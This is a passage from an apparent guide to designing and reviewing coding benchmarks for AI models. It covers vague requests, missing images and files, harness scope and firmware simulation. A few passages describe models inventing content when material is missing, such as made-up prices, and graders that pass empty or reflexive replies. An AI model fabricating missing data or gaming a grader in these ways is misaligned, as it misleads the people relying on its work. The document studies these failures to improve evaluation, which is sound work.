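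A model can also fail a fair task by overlooking a convention visible throughout the codebase, so its failure does not prove that the information was missing. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares the information agents gathered with a checked list of what they were expected to establish before coding. Agents were best at capturing the intent and scope of an issue. They did worse on interfaces, code structure and the meaning of data, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex covering only 42.0% of the points about structure.

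### Higher scores on vague requests

In WebCoderBench, Liu and colleagues found that models did best on vague requests, even though requests for new web applications come with no codebase to clarify them. Averaged over all models, the overall score was 5.98% for vague requests, -0.55% for intermediate ones and -0.02% for clear ones.

These percentages are not pass rates. WebCoderBench has 24 measures of quality, each scored from 0 to 100. Liu and colleagues convert each score to a z-score:

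z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the score on one measure, μ is the average for that measure, and σ is its standard deviation. The overall score is a weighted sum of the z-scores. The weights sum to 1 and come from a survey in which 141 valid respondents ranked what mattered to them. A score of 5.98% therefore means that the applications for vague requests were about 0.06 standard deviations above average, not that they met 6% more requirements.

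On the same scale, the best model, GPT-5-High, scored 13.81% and the worst, GPT-4o, scored -38.65%. The difference in scores between vague and clear requests is about a ninth of the difference between those two models. The vague-clear difference is based on only 78 vague requests, and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

After inspecting the results by hand, the researchers concluded that vague requests give models more freedom and fewer requirements to violate. The contact form in the guidelines, for example, has several exact details that a model can get wrong, while the efficiency tool has none.

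This explanation is plausible, but it can apply directly only to the measures that compare an application with its request, which carry 36% of the weight. The rest, such as loading speed and code quality, apply to any web page. Liu and colleagues do not break these measures down by how clear the request was, so the advantage could also come from vague requests producing simpler pages with fewer faults.

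The clarity labels also don't show which parts of a request are left open. A user can describe an app's functions precisely without saying how it should look. For every model that attempted the full set, between 485 and 487 tasks had no visual-match score. This number barely varies across models, which suggests that most of these tasks had no visual requirements to check. At most 78 of them can be vague, so more than 400 are clear or intermediate requests. Liu and colleagues exclude the missing scores from the averages instead of counting them as zero.

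The finding supports keeping vague requests when the checklist is minimal, because models evidently don't lose marks for failing to guess what the request leaves out. It is much weaker evidence that models understand vague requests well, since a short checklist gives a poor application few chances to fail.

### Writing the missing specification

A benchmark builder who wants a stricter test can supply the missing details, as Lei and colleagues did with the design documents for WebCompass. The builder adds them once, before testing, so every model gets the same requirements.

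The drawback is that, with these documents, the benchmark measures how completely a model carries out a long list of instructions, not whether it could have produced a sensible list from the user's own sentence. When models built sites from the documents, their most common error was leaving out a required feature. Across all the benchmark's generation tasks, which also include sites built from images and videos, Gemini 3 Pro's score for implementing the specification fell from 89.83 on easy tasks to 37.64 on hard ones.

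Judging against detailed requirements is also a recurring expense. The judge that agreed best with people, Claude Opus 4.5, cost an average of $4.66 per task. At that rate, judging one model on all 123 text-to-site tasks would cost about $570. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.02 per task, but its scores on generation tasks correlated less well with human scores (0.76, against 0.93 for Opus).

### Revealing the details over several rounds

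Asuka-Bench keeps the request vague and reveals the requirements through feedback. To build its 50 tasks, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a full specification for each application, then reduced it to a short request. One request is for a shopping website with a product list, a shopping cart and a user system. The coding model sees the request but not the specification.

An agent then opens the site in a browser and runs tests derived from the hidden specification. Another language model simulates the user and turns the failures into written feedback, which the coding model uses to revise the site. In the main experiment, each model built the site once and revised it twice.

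The first-round tasks are deliberately underspecified. For example, the specification for the shopping site includes a particular way of loading products as the visitor scrolls, but the short request omits it. A first-round score therefore depends partly on lucky guesses, and reporting it alone would be unfair. The feedback makes the task fairer because it identifies what the model missed.

Wang and colleagues compared this procedure with a single attempt at the full specification, using six models. After the first round, the models scored 9 to 18 percentage points lower with the vague request. By the third round, every model scored above its full-specification result, by 8.7 to 26.6 points. But this comparison favours the vague requests, because feedback also exposes ordinary bugs, and the models had no chance to fix those when given the full specification. A fairer comparison would allow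 three rounds with the full specification too.

The order of the models also changed. Qwen3.5-Plus beat GLM-5 by 54.8% to 50.1% with the full specification, but GLM-5 won by 76.6% to 70.1% after three rounds starting from the vague request. This could mean that GLM-5 makes better use of feedback, but the confidence intervals around the three-round scores overlap widely, so 50 tasks are too few to be sure.

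The researchers also checked that the hidden requirements were achievable. They let Claude Sonnet 4.6 continue for eight rounds, and it eventually passed every test. Builders who deliberately withhold information need a check like this, because impossible requirements could also cause a low score.

The procedure is slow and expensive. Three rounds averaged 64.5 minutes per project with one agent framework and 116.3 minutes with another, and the researchers skipped one combination of model and framework because it exceeded their budget. GPT-5.4 both judged the sites and played the user, so a wrong verdict could distort the score and mislead the coding model. Its verdicts matched human judgments in 93.35% of 3,576 checks. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, which is another reason to repeat the experiment with a different judge.

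### Scoring the questions a model asks

A benchmark builder can also let the model ask for what it needs. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) lists several benchmarks that allow this and notes that most involve single functions or repairs to existing code. It argues that missing requirements have wider effects when a model builds a whole project, because they can change the architecture and the public interfaces.

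ClarifyCodeBench shows how such scoring works. Fang and colleagues made its 419 tasks by deleting information from problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Of these tasks, 199 have one gap, 169 have two and 51 have three. For each gap, annotators wrote a key question and took the answer from the deleted text.

At each turn, the model must either ask one question or submit its code. GPT-4o checks whether the question matches a key question. If so, the model receives the answer; otherwise, it is told that there is no ambiguity on that point. The conversation lasts at most six rounds. Hidden tests then check the code.

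Fang and colleagues use two measures of questioning. The Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR) rewards a model for asking key questions early:

TKQR = (sum of hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) for i = 1 to n) ÷ (sum of 1 / log₂(i + 1) for i = 1 to min(n, K))

The model asks n questions about a task with K gaps, and hᵢ is 1 if question i matches a new key question and 0 otherwise. On a task with two gaps, a model that asks one irrelevant question, then one key question, and then stops scores 0.63 / 1.63, or 0.39. A model that asks one key question and stops scores 1, even though it has missed the other gap.

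Optimal Round Adherence (ORA) penalises stopping too early or too late:

ORA = exp(−(r − R)² / 2σ²)

R is the ideal number of rounds (one for each gap plus a final round for the code), r is the number the model used, and σ is about 0.425R. If r also includes the coding round, the model that stopped after one key question used two rounds instead of the ideal three and scores 0.73. ORA depends on the number of rounds but not on what the model asked, so a builder needs to report both measures.

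All six models did poorly, and even the best, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a TKQR of only 0.30 and an ORA of 0.50. On tasks with two gaps, no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of only 0.29 questions per task. Even with the chance to ask, the models' solve rates were 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points lower than on the complete problems. GPT-5 was the best at programming, solving 52.5% of the complete problems and 41.1% of the incomplete ones, but its TKQR was only 0.21. Newer models have replaced all six, so these results are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current models.

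The method depends on the deleted information being necessary, and in two of the paper's own examples it was not. In one, a program starts with a stack of 100 cards and processes at most 100 instructions, each of which adds or removes a card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card when the program removes one. That sentence was redundant, since 100 instructions cannot remove more than 100 cards. The model failed because it started with an empty stack, contrary to the request. In the other example, the annotators deleted a sample answer showing that a palindrome had to be the shortest possible, but the word "shortest" remained in the request. In such tasks, a model loses marks for not asking a clarifying question even though none is needed.

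Conversely, a model that identifies a real gap the annotators missed is told that there is no ambiguity. *ClarEval* (2026) has a similar limitation because its simulated user follows a script and recognises questions by matching keywords or phrases. A simulated user can also have too much information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues let GPT-5 answer questions using the complete issue, and warn that real users may know more or less than the issue contains.

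### Deciding a borderline request

A reviewer can apply these considerations in a fixed order. The "infinite block map" from WebCoderBench's guidelines, for example, could be a game or a diagram.

1. **List what the grader requires.** If nobody has written a checklist yet, have two reviewers draft one separately. For the map, one might list digging and placing blocks while the other lists adding and connecting boxes.
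2. **Trace each requirement to its source.** It should come from the request, the supplied materials, the codebase or a convention that almost every developer would follow. If every requirement has a source and they do not conflict, keep the request, however short it is.
3. **Look for contradictions.** If no result could satisfy the whole request, check whether the user resolved the conflict in a later message. If not, remove it.
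4. **Loosen the grader where possible.** Delete requirements without a source, or accept more ways of meeting them, as long as the remaining checks still show whether the user got something useful.
5. **If an essential detail is still missing, return to the benchmark's claim.** Add the detail to the request if the benchmark tests coding from clear instructions, and label the request as rewritten. *RealSWE* (2026), which studies short requests like those of real users, suggests what to add first: the desired behaviour for a bug fix and the motivation for a new feature. If the benchmark tests clarification, supply the detail through answers or feedback. Otherwise, remove the request.
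6. **Tell the model how to handle the gaps that remain.** In a benchmark without conversation, a model that stops to ask a question delivers nothing. The coding instructions in *SWE-Clar* (2026) tell the agent to choose a reasonable implementation for unspecified details without inventing extra mandatory rules.
7. **Try out the grader.** Anthropic recommends a reference solution that passes every check, and tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. For an open-ended request, the grader should also pass a second solution that looks quite different. If strong models fail in every one of many attempts, inspect the task again before concluding that it is hard.

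The map request fails at step 4. The two checklists share little beyond showing blocks and letting the map grow, and a page could do both and still be useless as a game or a diagram. If the benchmark allows questions, the builder can keep the request and have the simulated user say whether they want a game or a diagram. If the benchmark gives the model only the user's original words and one attempt, the builder should remove the request.

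## Screening for missing images, files and links

A request can be clear and coherent and still rely on something the model never receives. WebCoderBench's reviewers rejected a request for a photo wall because the user's photos were missing. A benchmark builder can also have an image on file but send the model only its web address. A reviewer therefore has to check what reaches the model as well as what the builder collected.

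### Six kinds of missing material

Coding agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools and often no internet access. This adds several ways for material to go missing.

| Missing material | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment never collected | "Use the price list I attached", with no price list | Compare the attachments listed in the original message with the stored files, and search for words such as "attached" and "screenshot" |
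| Dead link | A design on a site that has since closed | Open every link at collection and again before release, and look at the page, since a login form or error message can load normally |
| Link out of reach | A live page, but a container with no internet access | Open the link from inside the container |
| Image sent as a bare address | A screenshot that reaches the model as a line of text | Log the exact message the model receives and count the images in it |
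| Reference to another issue or commit | "Same problem as #1234" | Search for issue numbers and commit identifiers (the codes git gives to saved changes), then read what they point to |
| Tool absent from the container | Instructions to use git in a container without git | Run every command the request names, and search agents' logs for "command not found" |

In Wang and colleagues' git example, the project also comes as a flat snapshot with no history, so installing git would not repair the task. A reviewer would discover this only by running the command. When their automated auditor could read logs of past attempts as well as the task files, the share of tasks in which it found a major flaw rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks. This includes flaws of every kind, not just missing material.

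The grader can lack material too. The research group Epoch AI says on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it excludes 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks from its own runs because they do not run reliably on its system. Typical causes include tests that need network access, and such tests could fail a correct patch. These tasks may only need a better setup. Anthropic used 489 tasks for one of its models, then fixed the problems and ran all 500 for later models.

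### SWE-bench Lite's automatic rule

SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that is cheaper to run. To get self-contained bug fixes, the SWE-bench team removed every task whose issue contained an image, an external link, a commit identifier, or a reference to another issue or pull request. It also removed tasks whose issues had fewer than 40 words. After applying further rules, mostly about the size of the fix, the team sampled the 300 tasks from what remained.

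A program can apply these content rules to thousands of issues without reviewers, but it can't determine whether a link matters. The reporter of scikit-learn-14520, for example, links to two places in scikit-learn's own code, which the model already has. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) describes another harmless case, an issue from the publishing system Quarto about a figure that disappears when its caption is empty. The reporter included a picture's address only because the figure needed an image, and any other picture would do.

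The 40-word minimum removes short issues even when nothing is missing. SWE-bench Multimodal includes tasks from Next, Alibaba's library of web page components. The median Next issue has 14 words, so the rule would remove more than half of the project's tasks. Twenty-six of its 39 tasks include text or images in a language other than English. If the program counts words by splitting text at spaces, a Chinese sentence may count as one word.

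The rule also misses some gaps. An issue that says "see the attached log" passes if the log disappeared without leaving a link behind.

A builder can avoid most wrongful removals by using the same patterns to choose which tasks a person should read. They can also label the tasks and let users decide. *SWE-rebench*, another collection of GitHub tasks, records which of Lite's rules each task breaks. One of its tasks, about a failure to import a project from a particular type of address, breaks the rule on links, but a language model gave its issue text a 0, the best level on OpenAI's scale.

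### How often an image matters

Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench Multimodal from the kind of task that Lite discards. Each of its 619 tasks has an image or video in the issue or the tests. The tasks come from 17 JavaScript projects for things like maps, charts and web page components. The SWE-bench website now lists 480 tasks.

The researchers judged whether the images were necessary in the 557 tasks with an image in the issue. They first read only the text and decided whether a developer could solve the task, consulting the code and the gold patch if they wished. Then they looked at the images and answered again. They counted the images as necessary if the answer changed from no to yes, and removed the task if it stayed no. They judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks.

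In one such task, a tool that colours code on web pages gives some quotation marks the wrong colour. According to the issue text, the tool treats them as punctuation, but only the screenshot shows the colour. Yang and colleagues concede that an experienced maintainer might guess the problem or reproduce it. They were also more likely to call an image unnecessary when the issue included code that reproduced the bug.

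The 83.5% comes from projects whose output is visual, so it may not apply to other software. In *CodeV*, Zhang, Zan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 159 tasks with images or videos from Python projects and excluded only four because the visual material was inessential and another four because software could convert it fully to text. In contrast, *SWE-PolyVision* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that another benchmark, OmniGIRL, started with 39 tasks with images and had 19 left after its builders removed images they considered unnecessary. Builders therefore need to review their own images instead of using another benchmark's rate.

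Yang and colleagues also tested a model with the images removed. The results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run with the SWE-agent JS agent on the 102 tasks set aside for development.

| Tasks | Solved with images | Solved without images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| Images necessary | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| Images unnecessary | 11.1% | 22.2% |

Removing images that annotators had labelled necessary halved the success rate, which supports the labels, though the model still solved some of those tasks. The score rose when images labelled unnecessary were removed, but this was probably chance, since that group had few tasks.

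Wu and colleagues tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, on tasks with at least two images or videos each. Access to the images changed which tasks the models solved but did not consistently raise their success rates. Technical faults left some results incomplete, so the researchers do not treat them as a clean ranking.

### Embedded images in SWE-bench Verified

The annotators who screened SWE-bench Verified may have seen images that the models do not. According to a footnote in OpenAI's instructions, OpenAI later told them to assume that images embedded in an issue would be visible. An annotator could therefore rate an issue as clear because of a screenshot. Since this clarification came later, annotators may have rated some issues under a different assumption.

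During evaluation, OpenAI gives the agent only the issue text, where an embedded image is a line of code containing the image's address. A web browser replaces that line with the picture, but the model receives only the address. According to Wu and colleagues, the standard procedures for SWE-bench Verified and nine related benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, supply readable images in 0% of tasks. A maintainer reading the issue in a browser would see the pictures, although Epoch AI writes that models receive "what a repository maintainer would see".

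An agent with internet access could download the screenshot, but it would also need a tool to view it. Internet access might also let the agent find the developers' fix on GitHub, so granting it is a poor way to supply a missing screenshot.

The mismatch probably affects a small share of tasks. Zhang and colleagues found images or videos in 128 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, or 5.6%. The share was much higher for two charting libraries, seaborn (45.5%) and matplotlib (27.2%). They did not count SWE-bench Verified separately. At the same 5.6% rate, it would have about 28 such tasks, but OpenAI's screening may have changed the proportion. One such task in Verified is pylint-4551, whose issue text includes an image link.

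Searching the 500 public issues for image code would give the exact number that contain images. Many of those issues may be clear without their pictures, so reviewers would have to rate them again while looking at exactly what the model receives to find the flawed tasks.

### Restoring, describing or replacing the material

The most faithful remedy for missing material is to restore the original. Yang and colleagues kept only image and video links that still worked, then downloaded everything the issues linked to in case the links later expired. The original SWE-bench did not include this step.

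About 17% of the tasks link to an online code editor, where the person who reported the bug has set up a small page that shows it. The researchers wrote programs to extract the code from the most common editors and copied the rest by hand. They also added parts that the editors normally supply, such as HTML tags, so that the pages would run elsewhere. The agent then received each page as files in a folder.

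When a request refers to another issue, a benchmark builder can copy the relevant text into the request. That text should date from before the fix, because later comments may reveal the solution.

Benchmark builders can describe images in words for models that can't read them. For WebCoderBench, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe only what was visible in each image, and gave these descriptions to the text-only models. They wanted to compare models on inputs each could handle, without giving text-only models a zero or leaving them out.

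Image descriptions can help considerably. CodeV, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, describes the images in an issue before another program attempts the repair. On their 133 tasks, it raised the number solved from 10 to 17 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 8 to 13 with DeepSeek-V2.5. But CodeV also adds a structured summary of the whole issue, so the descriptions may not account for all of the gain. The choice of model for describing the images made little difference. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B doing the repairs, the two smaller versions of the describing model each led to 17 solved tasks and the largest to 15.

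An image description can also give the model too much help. CodeV has the model that describes images analyse each one in light of the reported problem, which may do part of the diagnosis. This is useful in a repair tool, but it makes a benchmark unfair if only some models get the analysis. Wu and colleagues avoid this by adding no descriptions and keeping the issue text the same whether or not the model can see the images.

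Placeholders work when the picture is only content for the page and its details don't matter. If the bakery owner wants a gallery of cakes, a model can build it with sample pictures and the owner can replace them later. Placeholders don't work if the user wants the page to copy an attached design, or forbids substitutes, as in the photo-wall request.

The grader has to accept the placeholders too. One of WebCoderBench's quality measures looks for images from known placeholder sites and for distorted or repeated images. It scores a page by this formula:

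score = 100 × (1 − log₂(1 + b / (n + 1)))

b is the number of badly used images and n is the total number. A page with four images, all from placeholder sites, would score about 15 out of 100, so a builder who tells models to use placeholders should switch off a measure like this for those tasks.

If the builder cannot recover the missing material, and neither a description nor a placeholder can adequately replace it, the builder should usually remove the task. The builder should record these removals separately from removals for unclear wording, because better data collection could prevent many cases of missing material.

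### Lower scores on requests with images

In WebCoderBench, models did worse on requests with images. The overall score, averaged over all models, was -8.68% for these requests, 0.85% for text-only requests and 1.54% for requests with links. The difference between image and text-only requests is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or nearly a fifth of the difference between the best and worst models. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are still unreliable at turning visual content into page structure.

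This result alone does not show that materials were missing. The builders had the images for all these requests, and the requests may have been harder. The score also averages models that saw the images with models that read descriptions, including the four DeepSeek models, and Liu and colleagues do not report the two groups separately. The grader could also contribute to the result, because the model that judges whether a page matches the requested appearance reads the page's code, not a screenshot.

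In the 28 requests where the user wanted the image itself on the page, a text-only model that received a description still had no picture file to put there. A description is a better substitute when the image is only an example to follow.

In 29 of the 36 requests with links, the user wanted the model to use the linked page as an example. The builders passed the links as text, and Liu and colleagues do not mention giving the language models a way to open them. The models may therefore have worked without seeing the example, yet requests with links had the highest average score of the three groups. With so few requests, the small lead means little, and models may know famous sites from training. Still, a builder can't rely on low scores to reveal missing material.

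### Testing whether a model reports the gap

A benchmark builder can also keep a task with missing material to test whether the model notices. A developer told to "use the price list I attached" would tell the page's owner if the list was missing. A model that makes up prices instead could cause real trouble if the owner publishes the page.

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far don't accept such a reply. WebCoderBench prompts the language models to return only code. SWE-bench requires a patch, so a model that correctly reports something missing gets no credit.

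Experiments with missing information come close to this test but do not settle the question. In ClarifyCodeBench, models rarely asked about the missing details, but the annotators had deleted sentences from programming problems, not files. Yang et al. and Wu et al. withheld images but scored only whether the patch worked, so a model that asked for the screenshot would get the same result as one that guessed wrongly.

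A direct test would use two copies of each request, one with the file and one without. The model should do the work when the file is present and identify the missing file when it isn't. The builder needs both results, because a model that always reports a missing file would pass if tested only on the incomplete copies. The grader should also require the model to name the file, so that an empty reply doesn't pass, as it did in τ-bench.

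The model could report the missing prices and still build the cake page, using clearly marked sample prices and telling the owner to replace them. The grader should accept this unless the user has ruled out substitutes.

The test is fair only if the task requires the file. Yang and colleagues' annotators judged that about one in six tasks with images did not need them, and a model should not be penalized for ignoring a missing image in such a task. Reviewers can apply the same procedure, judging each request first without the file and then with it, and keep only the requests where the file changes their judgment.

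## Screening for non-web languages, frameworks and hardware

Even when a request is clear and includes all its files, a benchmark builder may reject it because of the language, framework or device the user wants. The target may lie outside the ability the builder wants to measure, or the harness, the software that runs and grades each result, may be unable to handle it.

The ESP32-S3 demo in WebCoderBench's guidelines is unsuitable because code for a chip and a touch panel is no evidence of skill at building web applications, and because a browser cannot run it. WebCoderBench excludes React apps only because of the harness. They are web applications, and many professional developers would choose React to build them.

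Requests outside the benchmark's stated scope can be removed safely, since nobody should read the score as evidence about them. If a request is within scope but the harness doesn't support it, removing it leaves part of that scope untested. The builder then has to extend the harness or narrow the stated scope, for example from "web applications" to "web pages in plain HTML".

### Native HTML and simulated back ends

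Liu and colleagues defend limiting WebCoderBench to native HTML partly by saying that front-end functions, which run in the browser, cover most of what users need. They do not report how many of their 5,000 sampled requests needed more than front-end functions. They also say that models still struggle with complex full-stack work, which combines a page with a server and often a database. That difficulty is a weak reason to exclude such work, because a hard task is useful if it has a sound grader.

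Their practical reason is stronger. Of WebCoderBench's 24 quality measures, 20 take the application's code as input. One counts comment lines, and another looks for page elements with "card" in their names. A build tool converts React source files into the files a browser loads, often stripping out comments. The same application could therefore get different comment scores depending on which files the harness reads.

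The limit also applies to the models' output. Liu and colleagues told the 12 language models to use only native front-end languages. In longer instructions to the two agents, Manus and MiniMax Agent, they banned frameworks such as React, said that no database or back end was necessary, and asked for mock data (invented records that replace a real source) wherever a function would need either.

These instructions keep a task and the user's wording, but the model builds a demonstration instead of a working site. On a real bakery site, a customer's order goes to a server and the owner sees it. With mock data, the page can display "Order received" even though the order never leaves the customer's browser.

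This could affect a sizeable part of the benchmark. Annotators labelled 302 of the 1,572 requests complex or highly complex, and the definitions of those levels include payment services and real-time collaboration between users. They may have labelled some requests this way only because of an elaborate interface. But the guidelines also give the example of a team planning board that updates for every member at once, and a page without a server can generally only simulate the other members.

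The 43 highly complex requests had an average score of 4.82%, while averages for the other four complexity levels ranged from -1.11% to 0.94%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because complex requests give models more detail to work from. Another possible cause is that the models did not have to build the hardest part. The grading instructions also fit such tasks awkwardly. For one measure, a judging model checks whether payments and bookings are safe against duplicate submissions, but when the payment service is simulated, the judge can assess only the simulation.

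The limit may disadvantage agents that normally set up a framework project with a server. MiniMax Agent scored 4.43%, while MiniMax-M2, the model it is based on, scored 7.89%. Liu and colleagues blame the agents' use of online resources and the greater complexity of the pages they produce. The framework ban could also have contributed, but the agent had different instructions and attempted only 165 of the requests, so the comparison cannot separate the causes.

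A model that follows a user's choice of framework may also be at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues told the models that drafted the checklists to leave out demands such as "must use Vue framework". If reviewers missed a task that asked for Vue, a model could ignore that request without losing checklist marks. WebDev Arena has the opposite bias, because it tells every model to use React. A model's rank on either benchmark may partly reflect how well it handles the prescribed technology.

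### Running frameworks and servers

For WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues built a harness that accepts static HTML and projects built with four common web tools: Vite, Next, Create React App and Astro. It identifies the tool from the project's configuration files, builds the application and adds a counter to each JavaScript statement. The counters show which code has run, so the harness can direct the exploring agent towards functions it has not tried.

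Adding the counters failed for only seven of 6,273 applications. Four used a form of React code that the counting software could not read, two had an unusual project structure, and one became too large to deploy. The team still explored and scored all seven, without the counters. A request's framework is therefore a poor reason to reject it if the grader can judge the running application instead of its source code.

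Accepting frameworks gives models more ways to fail. Nine of the 369 applications made by Claude Opus 5 could not be deployed, for reasons such as missing files and wrongly declared network ports. A single HTML file avoids most of these faults, but they are still relevant to the score because an application that does not start is useless to the person who asked for it.

WebCraftBench still leaves out back ends, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the engineering effort required. The earlier Web-Bench includes them. According to *Signal or Noise?* (2026), Web-Bench's 1,000 tasks cover four front-end frameworks, two server frameworks and databases, and scripts grade the results by operating a browser. Experts wrote the tasks, so they could specify whatever the scripts would check. Real users rarely give that much detail, which makes it harder to combine this technical range with authentic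 requests.

### What narrow scope leaves out

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, measured how far a benchmark's narrow scope can depart from actual use. They studied instructed code editing, in which a developer describes a change to existing code and a model makes it. Of the more than 150 coding benchmarks they surveyed, only CanItEdit (105 problems) and EDIT-Bench (108 problems) met their criteria, which included human-written instructions and grading by tests.

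| | Real use | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 20–30% | 100% | 89.8% |
| TypeScript | Most-used language on GitHub | 0% | 0% |
| Back-end development | 26% | 0% | 13.9% |
| Front-end development | 20% | 0% | 10.2% |
| AI and machine learning | 7% | 12.4% | 36.1% |

Back-end and front-end work make up 46% of real editing, but only 24.1% of EDIT-Bench and none of CanItEdit. Algorithm problems make up 68.6% of CanItEdit, compared with 18% of real editing. Neither benchmark has any tasks on documentation, build settings, automated checks or routine upkeep, which account for 31.4% of human-written pull requests. Either score would therefore give a company almost no direct evidence of how well a model could maintain a TypeScript website.

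Experienced programmers wrote CanItEdit's problems by hand, so its narrowness reflects their choices. EDIT-Bench's narrowness is harder to explain, because its problems come from users of Copilot Arena, a code-editor extension that is also the source of the real-use shares for back-end, front-end and AI work. Problem selection may explain part of the difference, since five programmers had to write the tests by hand and a self-contained Python function is usually easier to test than a web page connected to a server.

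Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur do not test that explanation, and the comparison is imperfect. Copilot Arena mainly collected code completions, where a model continues what the developer is typing, and people may want help with other kinds of work when they write an instruction. A language model also sorted the benchmark problems into categories, which adds uncertainty. Both issues could change the percentages, but they do not affect the absence of TypeScript.

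A benchmark's scope can also narrow when no screening rule restricts it. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, Epoch AI, 2025) examines the 500 tasks left after OpenAI's screening. Nearly half come from the web framework Django, and five of the 12 Python projects supply more than 80%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, new features 9% and restructuring of existing code 4%. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish 91% of the tasks within an hour.

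SWE-bench had no rule against large features. Brand and Denain attribute the prevalence of small, isolated bugs to how tasks were selected. Requiring a merged pull request that also changes the tests favours such bugs, and screening for clarity then removes issues that an engineer might have solved with more context. They conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python projects, which is a much narrower skill than software engineering as a whole.

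A builder can detect this kind of narrowing by counting languages, types of work and source projects before and after each filter. If a clarity filter removes most of the new-feature tasks, for example, the builder can look for clearer feature requests or change the claim.

### Testing code for physical devices

Hardware requests are out of scope for a web benchmark, but other benchmark builders have found ways to test them. These requests usually call for firmware, the software that runs on a device and controls its sensors, buttons and displays. Firmware is hard to test mainly because it can compile without errors and still do the wrong thing.

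*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a light sensor that should alternate between measuring ultraviolet and ordinary light. An agent set one control bit wrongly, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and always reported zero. Indoors, a working sensor would also report about zero, so the printed readings looked right. The mistake appeared only when the agent raised the simulated ultraviolet level and the reading did not change.

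Such mistakes are common enough to make a lenient grader unreliable. Between 29.0% and 38.7% of the programs that compiled, depending on the chip, failed EmbedGym's hardware tests. Checking the messages that the firmware prints was little better, since 24.9% to 37.6% of the programs that passed this check still failed the hardware tests. Anyone adding firmware tasks to an ordinary coding benchmark therefore needs more than a compiler to grade them.

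The most direct method is to use real boards. For *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 tasks and tested them on three boards, one of them an ESP32-S3, with 23 kinds of attached parts. They compared three ways of giving the agent background knowledge, which made 378 combinations, and ran each five times. A person had to check the hardware's behaviour, which took about 100 hours for one language model. Testing eight models the same way would take about 800 hours.

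Real boards can also make a task flawed. With expert guidance, the agent solved all but two of the 126 task-board combinations within five attempts. In one failure, a 5-volt clock module made the 3.3-volt ESP32-S3 unstable, which Li and colleagues say firmware alone could not fix. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that every task had a working reference solution on its board. The other failure involved a rotary knob. Manufacturers use different electrical signals for clockwise, so the request could not define the direction for every model.

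Simulation removes most of the manual work. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) uses it to keep experiments safe, repeatable and comparable across models. *EmbedAgent* (2025) has 126 cases that run in Wokwi, a browser-based simulator, but they cover only nine electronic components. Zhao and colleagues point out that EmbedAgent's harness must hold each state for two seconds to allow for delays, so it cannot check timing in milliseconds. Li and colleagues chose real boards because they considered existing simulators too inaccurate about timing and attached parts.

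Several of the same researchers built EmbedGym to overcome these limits. It runs the same compiled program that a developer would load onto the chip and connects it to software models of 41 parts. Each test follows a timetable. In one, the harness sets a temperature sensor to 31 °C, presses a button one second later, and then checks that the display shows "31" and the alarm light is on. The benchmark has 598 tasks, including 200 for the ESP32-S3.

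To check the simulator, the researchers ran 60 programs on real boards, 30 that had passed in simulation and 30 that had failed. The results matched for 59. The other program read a compass chip incorrectly. It failed in the simulator, which followed the chip's official documentation, but passed on the board, which had an imitation chip that worked despite the mistake. With only 60 programs, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 91%.

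Most of the effort goes into building the system, which took about 32,300 lines of code. In a trial with 16 parts and 26 tasks, AI agents wrote the part models, tasks and tests. A task took 66 minutes and cost $7.94 on the first chip, then took 30 minutes and cost $1.97 for each additional combination of chip and programming framework. People spent an average of 4.6 minutes per task choosing documents, approving specifications and checking the reference solution on a real board.

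With full access to the simulator, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 98.2% of the finished tasks at an average cost of $0.032 each, or about $19 for the whole set. The researchers had also used GPT-6.1 Sol to write the tasks and to decide whether failures in trial runs were the solver's fault, which may have favoured it. Anyone who copies the method should therefore use different models for building and testing.

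Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed the embedded benchmark *RealEmbedBench* to measure work on the application layer, the part of a device's software that does not control the hardware directly. They collected developers' online posts, discarded those about pure hardware debugging, and chose their task types by studying the rest. Pure hardware debugging falls outside the application layer, so a better simulator would not be a reason to include it.

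### Requests that combine a web page and a device

Some requests mention hardware but mainly call for a web page. WebCoderBench's final set includes ten requests for interfaces to connected devices, so its reviewers evidently did not reject every request that involved hardware.

Suppose a bakery owner writes, "Make a page that shows the temperature of my cake fridge and warns me when it gets too warm." The benchmark builder should first ask what the owner expects to receive. Here the owner expects a web page, and the sensor only supplies data, so the request is within the scope of a web benchmark. The task still needs to specify how the page will receive the readings.

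The builder can supply a small program that sends simulated readings and describe their format in the task. The grader then sends 4 °C followed by 20 °C and checks that the displayed number changes and a warning appears. This is a better test than letting the model invent its own readings, because a page with a hard-coded number and warning could look correct in a screenshot. EmbedGym has a virtual web server, database and message service that receive readings from simulated devices, and a builder could connect a web page to similar services.

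If the owner also wants the program that runs on the sensor, the model has to deliver both the page and the program. Grading only the page would let a model get full credit without writing the program. The builder can test both parts together, or split the request and label the page as a rewritten task. Otherwise, the builder should drop the request.

| Request | What the user wants | Decision for a web benchmark |
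|---|---|---|
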